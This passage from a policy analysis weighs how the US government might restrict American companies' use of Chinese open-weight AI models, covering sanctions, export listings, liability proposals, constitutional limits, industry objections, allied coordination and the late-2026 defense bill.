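The government could take either step without a new law, but the two have very different effects on an American user.

An Entity List entry restricts exports to a company but not downloads from it. In 2025, the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the list, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a summary of an Axios report. ChinaTechNews writes that this would effectively block American access to their technology, but Zhipu's listing hasn't done so. A listing might still deter cautious companies, which may be what some officials want.

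Treasury sanctions are more severe, because Americans generally may not deal in any property in which a sanctioned company has an interest. If Moonshot were sanctioned, Anysphere would have to end any paid agreement it had with the company. DoorDash has no contract with any Chinese developer, but it would face the question of whether Moonshot still had an interest in DoorDash's own copy of Kimi.

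A federal appeals court partly answered this question in 2024, in a case about Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the source of cryptocurrency payments. It ruled that the Treasury couldn't block the service's permanent software, because nobody could own or control it. Moonshot can't control DoorDash's copy of Kimi either. But it published the weights under a licence with conditions, which implies that it still claims rights in them, so the Treasury would have a better argument than it had against Tornado Cash. The Treasury could avoid the question by issuing a general licence that let existing users continue or gave them a year to move.

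The government had not tested any of this by late November. The September advisory on distillation called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", as quoted in Kelley (2026), *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. Zhou found in mid-October that the government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation. A Reuters story on AsiaOne reported on November 20 that officials had still not taken any punitive action. H.R. 8283 doesn't appear to have become law, and it will lapse in early January if it doesn't pass before then.

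Diplomacy is one likely reason. In April, Chan said that Trump might not want to upset Xi Jinping before a visit to Beijing planned for May. The same reason came up again with Xi's state visit to Washington in September and Trump's trip to Shenzhen in November. With meetings this frequent, the administration may never find a convenient time for sanctions.

### Could Washington ban a published model?

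Officials have considered going further than the chairmen. According to the July report, the administration had discussed ideas including public warnings from the NSA and the White House cyber office. Commerce officials had drafted rules that would have used the department's powers over technology supply chains against Chinese open-source models. Another idea was an executive order requiring companies that host Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability if the systems were later compromised.

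The liability order could have worked much like a ban. Suppose a host thought there was a one in 1,000 chance each year of a $10 million claim over a customer's model. That would add an expected cost of $10,000 a year:

0.1% × $10 million = $10,000

In the earlier example, Airbnb would pay its hosting provider $26,280 a year for a Chinese model, so the extra cost would add more than a third. Many providers would stop offering Chinese models rather than guess at the risk. Small companies would lose access first, because large ones could still run the models themselves.

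The drafts failed because officials worried about harming innovation. By July several of those officials had left, and national security advocates had gained influence. But the administration was leaning towards purchasing rules, threats of listing and publicity about security flaws. One source told Axios that this approach would be "slower and more durable" than a ban.

A ban on private use would face serious obstacles. Chan told CNBC that such a ban is "ultimately impossible" because the weights are freely available online, and that it could raise First Amendment issues. The practical objection holds for individuals, since a 160-gigabyte file is easy to copy. But a large company like Airbnb, which has lawyers and auditors, would obey a ban even though it could get the file.

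Whether the First Amendment protects model weights is harder to judge. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that it protects source code, because programmers use code to express ideas to one another. People don't read weights for ideas, so a court could treat them as a working part of a machine. However, people use weights to produce text, and Americans have a right to receive speech from abroad. The Supreme Court ruled in 1965 that the Post Office couldn't require people to request foreign communist propaganda before delivering it. If the government justified a ban by citing Beijing's influence on a model's answers, it would invite comparison with that case.

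The government's best precedent for a ban is the Supreme Court's January 2025 TikTok ruling, which upheld a law requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell it or see it banned in the United States. The Court upheld the law mainly because the company could collect data on some 170 million Americans. The same reasoning would support a ban on using a Chinese developer's API, but it would hardly apply to model weights that run on servers in the United States and send no data to China.

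The Commerce Department's supply-chain powers rest on the 1977 emergency law, which doesn't allow the president to stop imports of "informational materials". In 2020 judges relied on that exception when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Congress could avoid the exception by passing a new law, but the First Amendment would still apply.

The chairmen's narrower proposals avoid most of these problems, because the government can choose what it buys, and regulators already set safety rules for power plants and pipelines.

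### The startups' letter and the replies to it

According to People's Daily, nearly 200 startups calling themselves the Little Tech Association wrote to the US government in the summer to oppose restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. They argued that barring American startups from using models available to their foreign rivals would stifle competition and act as a "tax on intelligence".

The phrase is fair if startups would have to move to closed models, which cost more than ten times as much in the support example. An equally good American open-weight model would add only a third to the bill. The size of the tax therefore depends mostly on what American developers offer, and the government would do less damage by helping them before restricting Chinese models. The letter also objects to a broader policy than the one the chairmen propose. Under the chairmen's recommendations, most startups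 could keep using Chinese models unless they sold to the government or to operators of sensitive infrastructure.

David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, objects to the motives behind restrictions. In July he wrote that the leading closed developers, "already a duopoly" by revenue, wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Axios's sources said that large AI companies or their allies had proposed limits on open-source models every few months. The companies' commercial interest is a good reason to check their claims, but it doesn't settle whether the claims are true. Sacks's objection also applies less to the chairmen, who want the government to support new open competitors to the closed companies.

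Established software companies have made a more cautious case. Dille (2026) reported on December 2, in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, that the Business Software Alliance had pointed to lower AI costs across many industries. Espinel had argued in August that the question was whether organizations would still be able to choose between open and closed models. But companies could still have that choice without any Chinese models if the American ones were good enough. The industry letter that Microsoft published likewise defends open weights in general rather than Chinese models in particular.

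Beijing's objections are the least convincing. The Chinese embassy told Reuters that politicizing technology would "only stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests". But Chinese officials have discussed limiting foreign access to the same models, and China blocks ChatGPT. People's Daily says that Chinese models account for more than 30 percent of American companies' weekly token use, with a peak of 46 percent, but it cites only "available data". If the numbers are right, they support the chairmen's case more than Beijing's, because the chairmen are worried about heavy use.

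Some of those who want companies to stop would prefer persuasion. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told CNBC that he expected both Congress and the executive branch to make clear that they didn't want companies to adopt these models. The State Department had already done so, telling CNBC that Chinese models "censor dissent" and reflect the Party's ideology. A company that hopes for federal contracts may avoid the models even without a law. The government can apply this kind of pressure quickly and at little expense, but companies can't challenge it in court as easily as a written rule, and it doesn't define what they should avoid.

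### Asking allies to do the same

Working with allies could mean agreeing on a common record of provenance, sharing test results or coordinating bans. The State Department has started with distillation. Reuters reports that it has been raising the issue with foreign governments since Kratsios's accusations in April. A shared standard would be useful to Airbnb, which operates in many countries and would rather prepare one list of models than 20. Japan's safety institute has already tested GLM-5.3, so sharing evaluations would require little more than agreeing on methods.

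It would be harder to persuade allied governments to ban Chinese models. Thomson Reuters, which uses Qwen, is based in Canada, and many companies in allied countries have the same reasons as Airbnb to choose a cheap model. Their governments may also hesitate to depend on American suppliers after Washington barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models in June. They would probably be more willing to adopt bans if the United States offered good open-weight models that nobody could later withdraw.

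### The defense bill and the new Congress

The annual defense bill is the best remaining chance to pass anything in 2026, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to add three export-control bills to it (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Bloomberg expected the text of the defense bill to be released within days.

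The export-control measures cover chips rather than American companies' use of Chinese models, but they could still affect that use by delaying later versions of Kimi or GLM. A provenance rule or a wider federal ban could go into the bill, as the restriction on DeepSeek did last year, but the December 4 report mentions neither. The chairmen published their recommendations only two weeks before the final negotiations, leaving little time to turn them into law.

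Democrats won the November elections and will take over the House majority in January (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). The majority party chairs the House's committees, so Moolenaar and Garbarino will lose their chairmanships and their control over hearings and subpoenas. The new House will also have to decide whether to renew the Select Committee, which, unlike the Committee on Homeland Security, expires at the end of each Congress.

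If the House renews the select committee, Ro Khanna and Bennie Thompson would be the natural candidates to lead the two committees. Khanna represents part of Silicon Valley, where many companies use Chinese models and some sell American alternatives. Neither man has publicly backed the report's recommendations. But Democrats supported the earlier work on DeepSeek and Moolenaar's bill on federal use, so a ban on Chinese models in government systems may have the best chance of passing. Whoever runs the committees, the administration could go ahead with its disclosure plan or sanctions.
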